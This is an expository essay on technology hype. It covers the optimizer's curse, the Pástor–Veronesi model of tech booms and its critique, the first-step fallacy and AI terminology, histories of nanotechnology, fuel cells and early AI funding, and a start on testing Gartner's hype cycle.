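James Smith and Robert Winkler named this selection effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It is weaker when some options really are better than others. In a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2007) reported that a simulation error had made the effect look too small in such cases. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.54 standard deviations on average, not the 0.22 they had published. At two standard deviations apart, the average shortfall is 0.21.

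Choosing the field with the highest estimate still makes sense. Suppose that the fields' true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 30 around 100. On average, the field that looks best out of ten will then have an estimated value of 165 and a true value of 133, which is well above that of a typical field but 32 less than the analyst expected. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes a remedy, which is to pull estimates towards the average before comparing them. Here the analyst should halve each estimate's distance from 100, because the errors vary as much as the true values do.

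The effect favours emerging technologies because estimates of their value are rougher. Suppose five mature fields and five new ones are all worth 100, but the estimates have errors of 10 for the mature fields and 50 for the new ones. A new field will have the highest estimate about nine times in ten. A new field will have the lowest estimate just as often, but few people write articles about the field that looks least promising.

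More opinions reduce the problem only if they are independent. If nine analysts each assess the ten fields separately and average their results, the errors shrink from 30 to 10 and the favourite looks worth 115 instead of 146. If eight of the analysts copy the ninth, nine people appear to agree, but the favourite still looks worth 146.

The selection effect follows mathematically from its assumptions, so observations can't refute it, but they can show that it didn't cause a particular disappointment. If selection is at work, the top-ranked fields should disappoint most, the middle ones should turn out about as expected, and the bottom ones should do better than expected. If fields in the middle of an old ranking disappointed as badly as those at the top, the forecasters must have been too optimistic about everything. Checking this requires keeping the whole ranking, including the fields that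 nobody went on to discuss.

### A boom without a mistake

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) tries to explain how share prices could soar and collapse around a new technology even though investors never overpay. In the model, nobody knows at first whether the technology would make the whole economy more or less productive. A few small firms use it, and investors learn from their results. If the expected gain is large enough, the rest of the economy adopts the technology, at a cost and irreversibly. In the main version, this decision comes exactly eight years after the technology appears. At the start, the chance of adoption is only about 2%.

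When a technology is new, uncertainty about a firm's growth raises its share price. A firm that is certain to grow by 10% a year will be 2.6 times its present size in ten years. A firm that is equally likely to grow by 20% a year or not at all will be 3.6 times its present size on average, because compound growth of 20% a year would make it 6.2 times as large. Investors can tolerate the risk because the firms are so small that their failure would barely affect anybody's total wealth.

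As good results come in, expected profits rise and so does the price. But the whole economy also becomes more likely to adopt the technology, and investors can no longer escape its risks by holding other shares. They demand a higher return for bearing them, so they pay less today for the same future profits. Suppose investors expect a payment of 100 in ten years and require a return of 5% a year. They will pay 61 today. If good news raises the expected payment to 120 but the required return rises to 10%, they will pay only 46, about a quarter less.

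Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories and separated those in which the economy adopted the technology from the rest. In the adopting histories, the new firms' value relative to their capital rose and then fell, on average over about five years. Investors in the model could not have profited by selling at the top, because they did not know that theirs was one of the rare technologies that would take over. Historians study the railways and the internet because they know those technologies did. The rise and fall in the model is not a bubble in the sense that investors paid more than reasonable beliefs could justify.

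The model has a clear weakness. Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran it using Pástor and Veronesi's own code and found that prices collapse only if the adoption date is fixed in advance. Just before a fixed date, a small piece of good news can change the outlook from no adoption at all to immediate adoption, so the risk jumps. If the economy can adopt the technology at any time, which is more realistic, each piece of good news brings adoption only a little closer. The risk then builds slowly, and rising profits outweigh it throughout.

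Pástor and Veronesi had reported that the flexible version gave similar results. But they had shown the ratio of the firms' price to their capital, which can fall while the price keeps rising if capital grows fast enough. Gutierrez and Ready tried sixteen combinations of the main settings and got no price collapse in any flexible version. They could produce a collapse in some cases, but only with settings they consider implausible.

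Unlike other explanations of a crash, the theory also predicts that, near the end, prices should fall while expected profits are still rising. Gutierrez and Ready found that profitability fell along with prices in the dot-com crash. That is only one episode, but it was Pástor and Veronesi's main modern example.

Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI boom*, a post on the European Central Bank's blog, that share prices are likely to fall whether or not today's prices are rational. For the rational case, they rely on Pástor and Veronesi but allow that strong enough profit growth could prevent the fall. If Gutierrez and Ready are right, that is closer to the usual outcome. Investors may still have been overconfident, which is Andersson and colleagues' other explanation, but then the case for expecting a fall does depend on whether prices are rational.

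In a different model, expectations that are temporarily too high can do lasting good. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) describes an economy that can settle at either a low or a high level of capital. Temporary optimism raises share prices, which encourages firms to build. If the optimism lasts until they have built enough, the economy moves to the high level, where wages are higher, and a later correction lowers share prices but leaves the equipment in place. If the optimism ends too early, the economy returns to the low level. It would be hard to tell during the boom which will happen, because the outcome depends on a threshold that nobody can observe directly.

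### Reading too much into a demonstration

Everyone in these models interprets each piece of evidence correctly. Real observers of a new technology often have to judge what a striking result means, and critics of AI have long argued that these observers judge it badly.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising AI research in the 1960s, called one such error the first-step fallacy. Observers see a program do something impressive in a simple setting and conclude that more work of the same kind will lead to general intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart likened this to counting a monkey's climb up a tree as progress towards the moon. The monkey is higher than before, but it will not get much further by climbing. Hubert Dreyfus took the idea of the fallacy from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and returned to it in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012).

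This error also occurs outside AI. Researchers who expected pig organs to behave much like human ones once they had overcome hyperacute rejection made a similar inference.

Still, a demonstration is some evidence. Suppose observers think there is a 5% chance that a system has a general ability, and that a general system would be three times as likely as a narrow one to pass a test. If it passes, the chance rises to about 14%. Staying at 5% would be a mistake, as would jumping to near certainty, which is Dreyfus's error. If the system then passes two more independent tests, each as informative as the first, the chance rises to 59%.

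This assumes that the observers see every test. If developers try twenty tests and show only the three that went well, the selection effect applies again and the successes are much weaker evidence. The best protection against the first-step fallacy is therefore a wide range of tests chosen by someone other than the developers. If progress on one task regularly predicted progress on very different ones, it would be reasonable to treat a first step as a step towards the rest.

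Identifying the fallacy shows that a conclusion is unsupported, not that it is false. Bar-Hillel himself, for example, argued in 1960 that no translation program could work out that "pen" means an enclosure in "The box was in the pen", because doing so takes knowledge about the sizes of things. Today's language models do this easily, along with much else that Dreyfus and Bar-Hillel doubted machines would do.

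The critics were still right about a good deal. The translation programs of 1960 relied on dictionaries and hand-written rules, and today's systems, which learn from enormous quantities of text, did not come from extending them. The enthusiasts had inferred too much from those early programs, and the critics then read too much into the programs' failure. An investor who funded rule-based translation because they expected machines to translate well one day would have lost money, even though the expectation proved correct.

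### Names that promise more than a test

People can also read too much into a result because of what its makers call it. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that colleagues named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. Labeling a routine "UNDERSTAND" does not show that it understands anything, but the programmer may soon forget this, and so may everyone who reads the code. McDermott suggested calling the routine "G0034" and seeing whether the programmer could persuade anyone that it understood. He thought his colleagues were mainly misleading themselves rather than lying.

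LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that the problem now extends to the field's public vocabulary. Polysemy means that one word has several related meanings. They call it strategic when a speaker benefits from a word's everyday meaning but can still retreat to a narrow technical one. The speaker need not intend to deceive anyone. It is enough that the misunderstanding is foreseeable and that funders, companies and the press reward the more exciting word.

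In the paper that popularised the term "chain of thought", "reasoning" meant that a language model wrote intermediate steps before giving its answer. The researchers left open whether the model was really reasoning, but the paper's title says that the method "elicits reasoning". A careful specialist could read the paper without being misled, while somebody who saw only the title would probably think of what people do when they work something out.

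Other words also have technical meanings that are narrower than their everyday ones. "Introspection" can mean that one model reports a fact about itself that a stronger model cannot recover, even with access to the first model's training data. "Alignment" suggests harmony with human values, but it often means that a system scores well on a narrower measure, such as a model of which answers people prefer. A politician who hears that a system is aligned may take this as a much broader assurance than the engineers meant to give.

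Physicists use "work" and "force" in special senses without causing much hype, so a technical meaning is not misleading merely because it differs from the everyday one. The AI terms are riskier because readers who take them in their everyday sense will expect abilities that nobody has tested. If people expected the same things of a system whether its makers described it as "reasoning" or as "writing intermediate steps", the terms would not be causing the harm that LaCroix and colleagues attribute to them.

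They also claim, more strongly, that artificial intelligence as companies advertise it does not exist. The argument about words can't establish that, because a label doesn't settle the question either way. Answering it requires measuring what the systems do. For example, if writing out intermediate steps lets a model solve hard problems that it otherwise gets wrong, "reasoning" describes something real about its performance, even if the process differs from a person's.

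Names that understate a technology can also mislead. LaCroix and colleagues describe language models as generating text by "statistical token prediction", or predicting the next word or piece of a word. This is accurate, but readers learn little from it about how difficult a problem such a system can solve, and those who take it to mean "glorified autocomplete" will expect too little. McDermott's advice applies to names that understate as well as names that overstate. A developer could report that G0034 had solved forty of fifty problems it had never seen, and let readers decide what to call that.

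## Case histories of nanotechnology, fuel cells and early AI

Nanotechnology, hydrogen fuel cells and early artificial intelligence all received public money because of what they might eventually do. US spending on nanotechnology kept growing although few products had appeared. Newspaper interest in fuel cells faded while engineers kept building them. AI lost much of its funding twice.

### Nanotechnology

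Nanotechnology means making things with structures about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. Many materials behave differently at that size, partly because a large share of their atoms lie at the surface. Supporters usually trace the field to a 1959 after-dinner talk about arranging matter on a tiny scale, which the physicist Richard Feynman gave for the American Physical Society in Pasadena. The historian McCray (2005) points out in *Will Small be Beautiful?* that Feynman never did any such research. The engineer Eric Drexler promised more in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which imagined protein-sized "assemblers" that could build almost any object.

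Many scientists scorned Drexler, but politicians listened to him, and Al Gore invited him to a Senate hearing in 1992. Later in the decade Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation (NSF), set out to win support for a national programme by making more realistic claims. A workshop he helped organise in 1997 produced a sober report on the state of research. McCray finds that the utopian language returned as the campaign for money intensified. Neal Lane, who served as President Clinton's science adviser, told Congress in 1998 about manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea McCray traces to Drexler. The following year the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, who had cancer, spoke to Congress about medical breakthroughs.

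Clinton repeated the promise on 21 January 2000. In *Remarks at the California Institute of Technology in Pasadena, California*, Clinton (2000) asked the audience to imagine materials with ten times the strength of steel, the Library of Congress stored in a device the size of a sugar cube, and tumours detected when they were only a few cells in size. He said the government had to pay because some of these goals would take twenty years or more. Elsewhere in the speech, he joked about companies that gained $3 billion in market value by adding ".com" to their names.

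The White House fact sheet *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000) proposed raising federal spending on nanotechnology from $270 million to $497 million, with roughly 70% of the new money going to university research. Congress approved about $465 million. In 2003, George W. Bush signed a law authorising a further $3.7 billion over four years. The *NNI Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* gives a total of nearly $47 billion since 2001, including a request of $1.45 billion for 2026. That request is about a third below the record $2.2 billion in the *NNI Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget*.

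By 2000, nanotechnology researchers had many results, but almost all were in laboratories. In 1990, two IBM scientists spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. APS News' *Physicists Urged to Rally in Support of Proposed Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000) describes a transistor made from a single carbon molecule that worked at room temperature, and magnetic particles 4 nanometres wide that arranged themselves in rows. In 2005, McCray named stain-resistant trousers and improved cosmetics as the main commercial products.

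Congress's own research service had warned that large-scale uses of nanotechnology were at least a decade away, but lawmakers had reasons other than the promise of self-repairing objects to vote for the programme. Federal funding for physics and engineering had been roughly flat since 1970 while the life sciences flourished, and nanotechnology offered a way to catch up. The money would also reach many universities, whereas critics of the Superconducting Supercollider, a giant particle accelerator, had complained that it would benefit one state and a small elite. Senator Trent Lott of Mississippi hoped that some of the new laboratories would go to places like his state.

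Still, the promise helped get the proposal noticed. At a physics meeting in 2000, Patricia Dehmer of the Department of Energy urged scientists to lobby because earlier initiatives had failed for lack of "buzz" in Congress. Clinton stopped his speechwriters from cutting nanotechnology from the State of the Union address, according to an interview in Semiconductor Digest.

### Old work and new money

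Scientists have described how the new funding led them and their colleagues to adopt the umbrella term "nanotechnology". Slate's *Why I'm Suffering From Nanotechnology Fatigue* (2016) is by a researcher who studied nanoparticles at Cambridge in 1989, when hardly anyone used the word. A decade later a colleague was calling it "a 14-letter fast-track to funding", and some scientists still admitted in private that it was a convenient label for their old work. Drexler made the same complaint in *Nano a gigantic label* (2003), although he had his own grievance because the programme had left out the molecular machines he wanted.

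The money raised by relabelling still did some good. Chemists, physicists and biologists who had worked apart began to work together, and The Conversation's *The BS and the science of nanotechnology* credits this with advances in DNA sequencing, cancer treatment, solar cells and batteries. But the broad name caused trouble for regulators. A Slate article observes that "nanotechnology" is a brand, which nobody can test for toxicity in mice. Carbon nanotubes may damage the lungs while another nanoparticle does no harm, and a rule for "nanotechnology" would have to cover both.

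The name "nanotechnology" also made forecasts hard to check. In 2001 the NSF published an estimate that nanotechnology would be worth $1 trillion a year by about 2015. In *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development*, Roco describes this as the value of products that nanotechnology would affect, based on information from industry. He divided that value by an assumed output of $500,000 a year per worker to get 2 million workers. People quoted the jobs figure beside the $1 trillion as if it were a separate forecast.

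Forecasts of the market that nanotechnology "affects" can include the full price of products that contain very little of it. If a $30,000 car has $30 worth of nanoparticles in its paint, one analyst may record $30 and another $30,000. Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* calls the method behind such forecasts highly inflationary. Roco (2011), in *The long view of nanotechnology development*, reported a world market of about $250 billion for 2009. A market study described by Nanowerk (2010) put that year's sales of nanomaterials, tools and devices at less than $12 billion. Its forecast for 2015 was $26 billion, while the highest forecast in circulation was $2.95 trillion.

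Critics can choose a convenient definition too. Issues in Science and Technology's *What's Behind Technological Hype?* compares the trillion-dollar forecast with the market for graphene and carbon nanotubes, which was far below $5 billion in about 2019. This comparison leaves out computer chips, whose smallest parts are well within the official size range for nanotechnology. The jobs forecast has a similar problem. The National Academies cite a 2004 study in which the number of manufacturing jobs stayed the same, which suggests that existing workers had moved to products with nanoscale parts.

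Clinton's examples are easier to check than the trillion-dollar forecast. People often put the text of the Library of Congress's printed books at about 10 terabytes. Six of today's 2-terabyte microSD cards hold more than that and take up about one cubic centimetre, so his promise about the Library has come true on roughly the schedule he gave. But chipmakers had strong commercial reasons to shrink memory anyway, and nobody knows how much the federal programme sped them up.

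Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, is light and strong but has been available only in very small pieces. Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated it in Manchester in 2004. In 2008, researchers at Columbia University pressed a fine tip into flakes stretched over holes about a thousandth of a millimetre wide and found that graphene was the strongest material anyone had measured. Geim and Novoselov won the Nobel Prize in 2010. In 2013 the European Commission launched a Graphene Flagship with a planned budget of €1 billion over ten years, hoping that Europe would profit from a European discovery.

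Manufacturers have since put graphene into tyres, tennis rackets and phones, mostly as an additive, but they don't build aircraft from flawless sheets of it. Konrad and Alvial Palavicino (2016), in *Evolving Patterns of Governance of and By Expectations*, describe the hype as a wave that moved through science, policy and markets. A single curve of excitement would hide this movement, because a ministry may be starting its programme just as some scientists lose interest.

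### Fuel cells after the headlines

A fuel cell combines hydrogen with oxygen to make electricity, and when it runs on pure hydrogen it gives off only water. It can power a car or supply a house with heat and electricity. The carmaker Daimler announced it would sell hydrogen cars in 2004, and Honda, Toyota and General Motors made strong statements of their own. Bento (2015), in *Investment in the infrastructure for hydrogen passenger cars*, considers these statements the main trigger for the hype of the early 2000s. The companies soon postponed the launch, blaming technical problems, high costs and the lack of filling stations.

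Some carmakers made both optimistic and cautious announcements about fuel cells in the same year. Bento reports a suggestion that the caution helped them, because governments in California and Europe might have set stricter emissions rules if they believed the technology was ready. The companies may have wanted the support that a promise can win without being obliged to keep it.

Hydrogen cars also needed an expensive fuel network. One estimate for Europe was €60 billion to serve 16 million cars by 2030, or €3,750 per car. Fuel companies would not build filling stations until enough people drove the cars, and few people would buy a car they had nowhere to fill. *On the relation between communication and innovation activities* (2015), a comparison of fuel cell cars with hybrids, finds that dependence on new infrastructure gives companies a strong incentive to raise expectations. Hybrids can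 use existing filling stations, so their makers have much less need to persuade other companies.

German-speaking newspapers covered fuel cells enthusiastically. The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung published 120 articles on them in 2001, compared with 170 on the death of Princess Diana in 1997. In *Hopes, Hypes & Disappointments*, Konrad and Ruef (2007) followed fuel cells for buildings and small power stations in newspapers, trade magazines, investment reports and funding programmes from 1993 to 2006. Press attention peaked in 2001 and then dropped, and people came to expect the products to reach the market later.

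Much of the work continued regardless. Konrad and Ruef list ten companies and consortia developing these fuel cells in Germany. There was no recent news of two, but others were still testing units in the field. The boiler maker Vaillant had gone from about 30 demonstration plants to 56 more advanced units. Regular conferences continued, and a new national programme was due to add about €50 million a year in public money.

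Konrad and Ruef give two reasons. First, people lowered their expectations of the product but kept the larger hopes that justified it, such as protecting the climate and securing the energy supply. Second, during the hype, supporters had set up associations, research networks and funding schemes that continued after media attention faded. *Technological hype and disappointment* (2012), a study of the hydrogen hype, fits the second reason. It found that disappointment did the most damage where high expectations had not led to stable institutions and long-term commitments.

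*Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment* (Konrad, Markard and colleagues, 2012) found that some organisations in the fuel cell field were much more sensitive than others to changing expectations. An average for the whole field can therefore hide many departures.

Van Lente and colleagues compared three fields that differed in the type of technology and in where people would use it. Internet telephony ran on connections that many customers already had, so a company could win them one at a time. Gene therapy had to pass trials in patients, and the death of eighteen-year-old Jesse Gelsinger in an American trial in 1999 set back the whole field. High-temperature superconductors, discovered in 1986, carry electricity without resistance, but only when very cold, and engineers struggled to turn the brittle ceramics into long wires. If the interaction of expectations at different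 levels explains how fields cope with setbacks, one cancelled product should matter less when investors still believe in the rest of the field, and a troubled field should last longer when society still wants the problem solved.

The three cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. A stronger test would compare fields that had similar technical problems but differed in whether they had built up associations and long-term funding before the disappointment.

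Continued work on a technology does not show that it is improving. The Swiss company Hexis installed more than 100 units of one fuel cell heater, then started again with four test units of its successor. Institutions created during a period of hype can sustain work on a technology through setbacks, whether the technology is good or poor.

Bento reports that annual fuel cell shipments grew from a few hundred in 2001 to more than 66,000 in 2013. Much of this growth came from a Japanese programme that had subsidised more than 40,000 home units by May 2013. Toyota began selling its Mirai fuel cell car in Japan in December 2014, ten years after Daimler's date. In a survey of the car industry that year, 69% of respondents considered fuel cell cars important for the industry's future, compared with 59% for battery cars. In 2024, buyers worldwide bought about 13,000 fuel cell cars and more than 17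 million battery cars and plug-in hybrids.

### AI from 1956 to about 1990

Artificial intelligence got its name from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. The organisers thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on one or more of the field's problems in one summer. In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, a learning machine designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to lead to a computer able to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The newspaper also reported that later versions would recognise people, call out their names and translate speech instantly. In the demonstration, a large IBM computer simulating the perceptron learned to tell left from right after fifty attempts.

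Some of the boldest forecasts about AI came from its researchers. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Press reports are less reliable evidence of what researchers predicted. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky later disputed the quotation.

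Machine translation was the first application to lose its backers. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences using 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, thought machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years. By the mid-1960s the US government had spent about $20 million on the research, and the funding agencies asked a committee under John Pierce of Bell Labs to judge the results.

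The committee, known as ALPAC, reported in 1966. It found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than the human translation the agencies could already buy, and cost about twice as much. It also found no shortage of translators, so the cost of even a much better program would have been hard to justify. ALPAC recommended more research on language and on tools for human translators, but American funding for machine translation largely ended.

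In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI. His 1973 report concluded that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised" (quoted in Wilson 2025, *NLP Meets the World*). His main technical objection was that methods that worked on small puzzles would fail on real problems because the number of possibilities grows too fast. A program that considers ten options at each step has 100 sequences to examine after two steps and 10 billion after ten. The council cut its support, and AI research survived at only a few British universities.

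American military funding fell at around the same time. According to *AI winter*, an archived Wikipedia article, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cut funding for university AI research in 1973 and 1974 and was frustrated with a programme on understanding speech. The programme's goal was a system that could handle 1,000 words. Harpy, a Carnegie Mellon program, achieved this in 1976, but speakers had to keep to a restricted grammar. DARPA did not fund the follow-up that researchers had hoped for. Congress had also told the military in 1969 to stop paying for research without a direct military purpose, so AI's results were not the only reason for the cuts.

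Interest returned with expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of rules taken from human specialists. In 1984, BusinessWeek announced on its cover that artificial intelligence was here (Scry AI, *The Second AI Winter and Resurgence of AI Between 1980-2010*). Investment reached around $1 billion in 1985, according to estimates in Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026).

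The early AI boom was based partly on real results. In a test published in 1979, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. They accepted 65% of the choices made by MYCIN, a program from Stanford, and between 42.5% and 62.5% of those made by Stanford's infectious disease experts. Yet doctors never used MYCIN routinely. Senator explains that diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job, so automating it saved little. XCON did go into daily use at Digital Equipment Corporation, where it worked out the parts needed for each computer the company sold and saved tens of millions of dollars a year.

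Companies that tried to repeat XCON's success found the programs expensive to build and maintain, and unreliable on cases the rules did not quite cover. Many of the programs ran on specialised computers called Lisp machines, and the market for these collapsed in 1987 as cheaper general-purpose workstations caught up. DARPA cut its new spending on AI the following year.

The computer scientist James Hendler argued in 2008 that three causes combined to produce this second AI winter. As Wilson summarises him, the American funding cuts of the 1970s took five to ten years to have an effect because projects already approved continued. Meanwhile, AI researchers had "disowned" expert systems that worked in industry and moved to topics where they had made less progress. Then cheap hardware disrupted the research groups and companies built around the old machines. The title of Phillips' 1999 thesis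 on AI companies of the 1980s, *If It Works, It's Not AI*, describes the second cause.

Hendler's account helps explain why useful programs kept appearing after the crash, which disappointment alone does not. By Senator's count, a conference that accepted only AI systems in actual use had 30 papers in 1989 and 16 in 1993, then stayed at 16 to 18 a year until 1996. Database companies built rule-processing into ordinary products. The paper counts are a rough guide, because the conference's organisers decided how many to accept, but they resemble the fuel cell story more than a field that had stopped working.

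The delay is harder to establish because public funding was rising again by 1983, when DARPA began a large new AI programme. According to Hendler, the earlier cuts were still taking effect at that time.

### Which promises came true

Most of these forecasts were decades too early, but many were right about what machines would eventually do.

| Forecast | Due | What programs did then | What happened |
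|---|---|---|---|
| Dostert, 1954: translation in important fields | 1957–59 | Translated about sixty prepared sentences | Narrow uses in the 1970s, good general translation in the 2010s |
| US Navy, 1958: recognise people, translate speech | No date | Told left from right | Both in wide use by the late 2010s |
| Simon and Newell, 1958: world chess champion | 1968 | Played weak chess | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
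| Simon, 1965: any work a man can do | 1985 | Solved puzzles and simple algebra problems | Not yet met in full |

Computers have also found and proved important new theorems, more than half a century after Simon and Newell's deadline. The sceptics also made mistakes. ALPAC saw no predictable prospect of useful machine translation, but the US Air Force was using a system called Systran by 1970, and from 1977 a Canadian program translated weather forecasts into French every day.

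Neural networks are the clearest case of a neglected technology that later mattered. They descend from the perceptron, the machine that the Navy had oversold. A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on what such machines could not do. The best-known example is that they cannot output yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on.

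To prove this, let the weights be *a* and *b* and the threshold be *t*. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the output must be no, so *t* is at least 0. With one input on, the output must be yes, so *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*. Then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the machine also outputs yes when both inputs are on, whatever the weights.

A second layer solves the problem. One unit turns on when at least one input is on, another turns on when both are, and a third turns on when the first unit is on and the second is off. But researchers in 1969 had no good way to train networks with several layers, and most gave up on the approach. A practical training method became widely known in 1986, but interest faded again in the 1990s. Geoffrey Hinton and a few colleagues kept working on neural networks, with modest Canadian funding from 2004. In 2012 a network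 built by Hinton's group won a major image recognition contest with an error rate of 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Today's language models are also neural networks.

Minsky and Papert's proof was correct, but it does not apply to networks with two layers. Funders who treated the failure of single-layer networks as evidence against every later version committed the first-step fallacy in reverse.

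### The argument from national rivalry

In all three cases, governments funded the technologies on the basis of promises and also made promises of their own. They often argued that if their country did not develop the technology, a rival would do so first.

Japan's Fifth Generation project helped prompt the United States and Britain to start large computing programmes of their own. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason, hold conversations, translate and interpret pictures. It eventually cost about 54 billion yen, roughly $400 million at the time. In 1983 the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned Americans about the project in a book subtitled *Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World*. That year DARPA started its Strategic Computing programme, with plans to spend up to $1 billion,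 and Britain began the £350 million Alvey programme for advanced computing, ten years after the Lighthill report.

The Japanese researchers built fast parallel computers for logical reasoning, but the project ended without producing machines that could converse and had little commercial effect. Rivals had committed large sums because they expected Japan to take a lead, which it never did. Language models can now do most of what the researchers promised, using methods they did not pursue.

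Advocates of nanotechnology also pointed to competition from Japan, whose trade ministry pledged about $225 million for the field in 1991. The body that hosted Roco's 1997 workshop had formerly been called the Japanese Technology Evaluation Center. McCray reports that some scientists were uneasy because Roco seemed to have already decided that the American effort was too small. Clinton's advisers wrote in 1999 that the leading country would have "great advantage in the economic and military scene for many decades". By 2003 South Korea had a $2 billion programme. Konrad and Ruef found that German-language coverage of fuel cells also invoked a "competition of nations".

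The argument that a rival might succeed first works without technical proof because it shifts attention from whether a technology will succeed to what happens if it succeeds elsewhere. Suppose a programme costs 10, officials give the technology a 5% chance of working, and the country would lose 400 if only a rival had it. The expected loss is 0.05 × 400 = 20, so a programme that would prevent it seems worth funding. Showing that the technology will probably fail doesn't change this, since officials already believe it will. A sceptic would have to show that the chance is below 2.5%, and early evidence is rarely good enough to distinguish 2.5% from 5%.

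Governments can also treat a rival's spending as evidence that a technology is promising, just as people in an information cascade rely on other people's choices. If Japanese officials are spending because they fear the Americans, each government is treating the other's fear as evidence about the technology.

The weak point is the figure of 400, which holds only if coming second is very expensive and the programme would prevent the loss. If the programme prevented only a quarter of it, the benefit would be 5 and the programme would not pay for itself. According to McCray's history, American lawmakers worried in the early 1990s that Japanese and European companies were making money from research done in American laboratories. If they were right, making the discoveries had not secured the commercial gains for the United States, and paying for more discoveries was an odd remedy. The argument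 is stronger where an early lead is hard to copy, as with some weapons, or where customers get locked in to one supplier.

National AI strategies use the same reasoning. *Talking AI into Being* (Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, 2022) compares those of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four present AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, and cite a proud national past and international competition to argue for state leadership. They differ much more in the kind of society AI is meant to serve. The Trump administration's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the United States as racing for global dominance in AI.

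By 2025 AI had produced results that the Fifth Generation project never did, so the chance in the calculation above was far higher than 5%. That strengthens the case for taking AI seriously, but estimating the loss from coming second requires separate evidence.

### Cases chosen because they were hyped

Historians write about nanotechnology and fuel cells because so many people once talked about them. A collection of such cases can show how promises spread and what people did when the promises failed, but not how often hype leads to disappointment or whether hype makes disappointment more likely.

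Suppose that 20 out of 100 new technologies attract a lot of hype and that 15 of those 20 disappoint. If 60 of the other 80 also disappoint, the rate is 75% in both groups and hype has made no difference. Someone who studies only the 20 hyped technologies can't discover this. Neural networks present the opposite problem, because they were neglected and people tell their story only because they eventually succeeded. Many other neglected technologies deserved neglect, and nobody writes their histories.

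*Expectations and beliefs in science communication* compares writing about gene therapy in Britain, Denmark and Germany in the early 1990s, when, by many accounts, the field was oversold. Over-optimism varied in strength among the three countries, although the laboratory results were available to all of them. The study suggests that different assumptions about science and scientists may explain this. Three countries are too few to confirm that explanation, but the variation shows that the technology alone did not determine how much hype it received.

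The end date also matters. A history of neural networks that stopped in 1975 would cover the exaggerated claims made at a press conference but miss the field's later successes. To avoid both problems, researchers need to list the technologies before anyone knows the results and fix the date for checking them in advance.

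## The hype cycle and past forecasts tested

Every year since 1995, Gartner has published a chart that places emerging technologies on the hype cycle, a curve on which expectations rise to a peak, collapse and then recover. Gartner chose the technologies before anyone knew how they would turn out, so the old charts allow a fairer test than a collection of famous cases does.

### A curve with five phases

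Gartner's analyst Jackie Fenn drew the hype cycle curve and named its phases in the style of *The Pilgrim's Progress*. Howard Fosdick (1992), in *The Sociology of Technology Adoption*, had already drawn a similar pair of curves for managers of corporate computer departments. One showed a technology's publicity and the other its usefulness, and publicity peaked first. For example, IBM announced its DB2 database in 1983, but it became usable only in 1987. By 1990 it dominated its market, and conferences were covering other topics. Fosdick admitted that he could not verify the pattern with numbers.

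Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, describe what a company should expect to see in each phase.

| Phase | What should happen | Share of intended customers using it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology trigger | A breakthrough or demonstration attracts publicity, but only prototypes exist | None |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Suppliers multiply, though their first products are expensive or hard to use | Almost none |
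| Trough of disillusionment | Early trials fail, the press loses interest, and suppliers close or merge | Under 5% |
| Slope of enlightenment | Better products appear, and customers learn where they help | Rising towards 30% |
| Plateau of productivity | Mainstream customers adopt the technology | About 30% and growing |

They expected most technologies to follow this pattern because people react in the same way to different new things. A normal technology would take five to eight years, a fast one two to four, and a slow one, such as nanotechnology, one or two decades. Gartner's Mark Raskino gives a range of 10 to 30 years in The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*.

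Linden and Fenn also allowed for exceptions. Some fast technologies skip the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies, including artificial intelligence, repeat the cycle. "Ghosts" work but stall because few people want them, and others become extinct when a competitor replaces them. With so many exceptions, and durations from two to thirty years, almost any history of a single technology fits the model, so the testable claim is that most technologies follow the curve.

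### How many technologies follow it

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined 46 technologies on Gartner's charts for the energy and utility industries from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels, and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it), they compared the results with counts of news articles and web searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's approach and recommended a mathematical model that would let its analysts calculate the technologies' positions.

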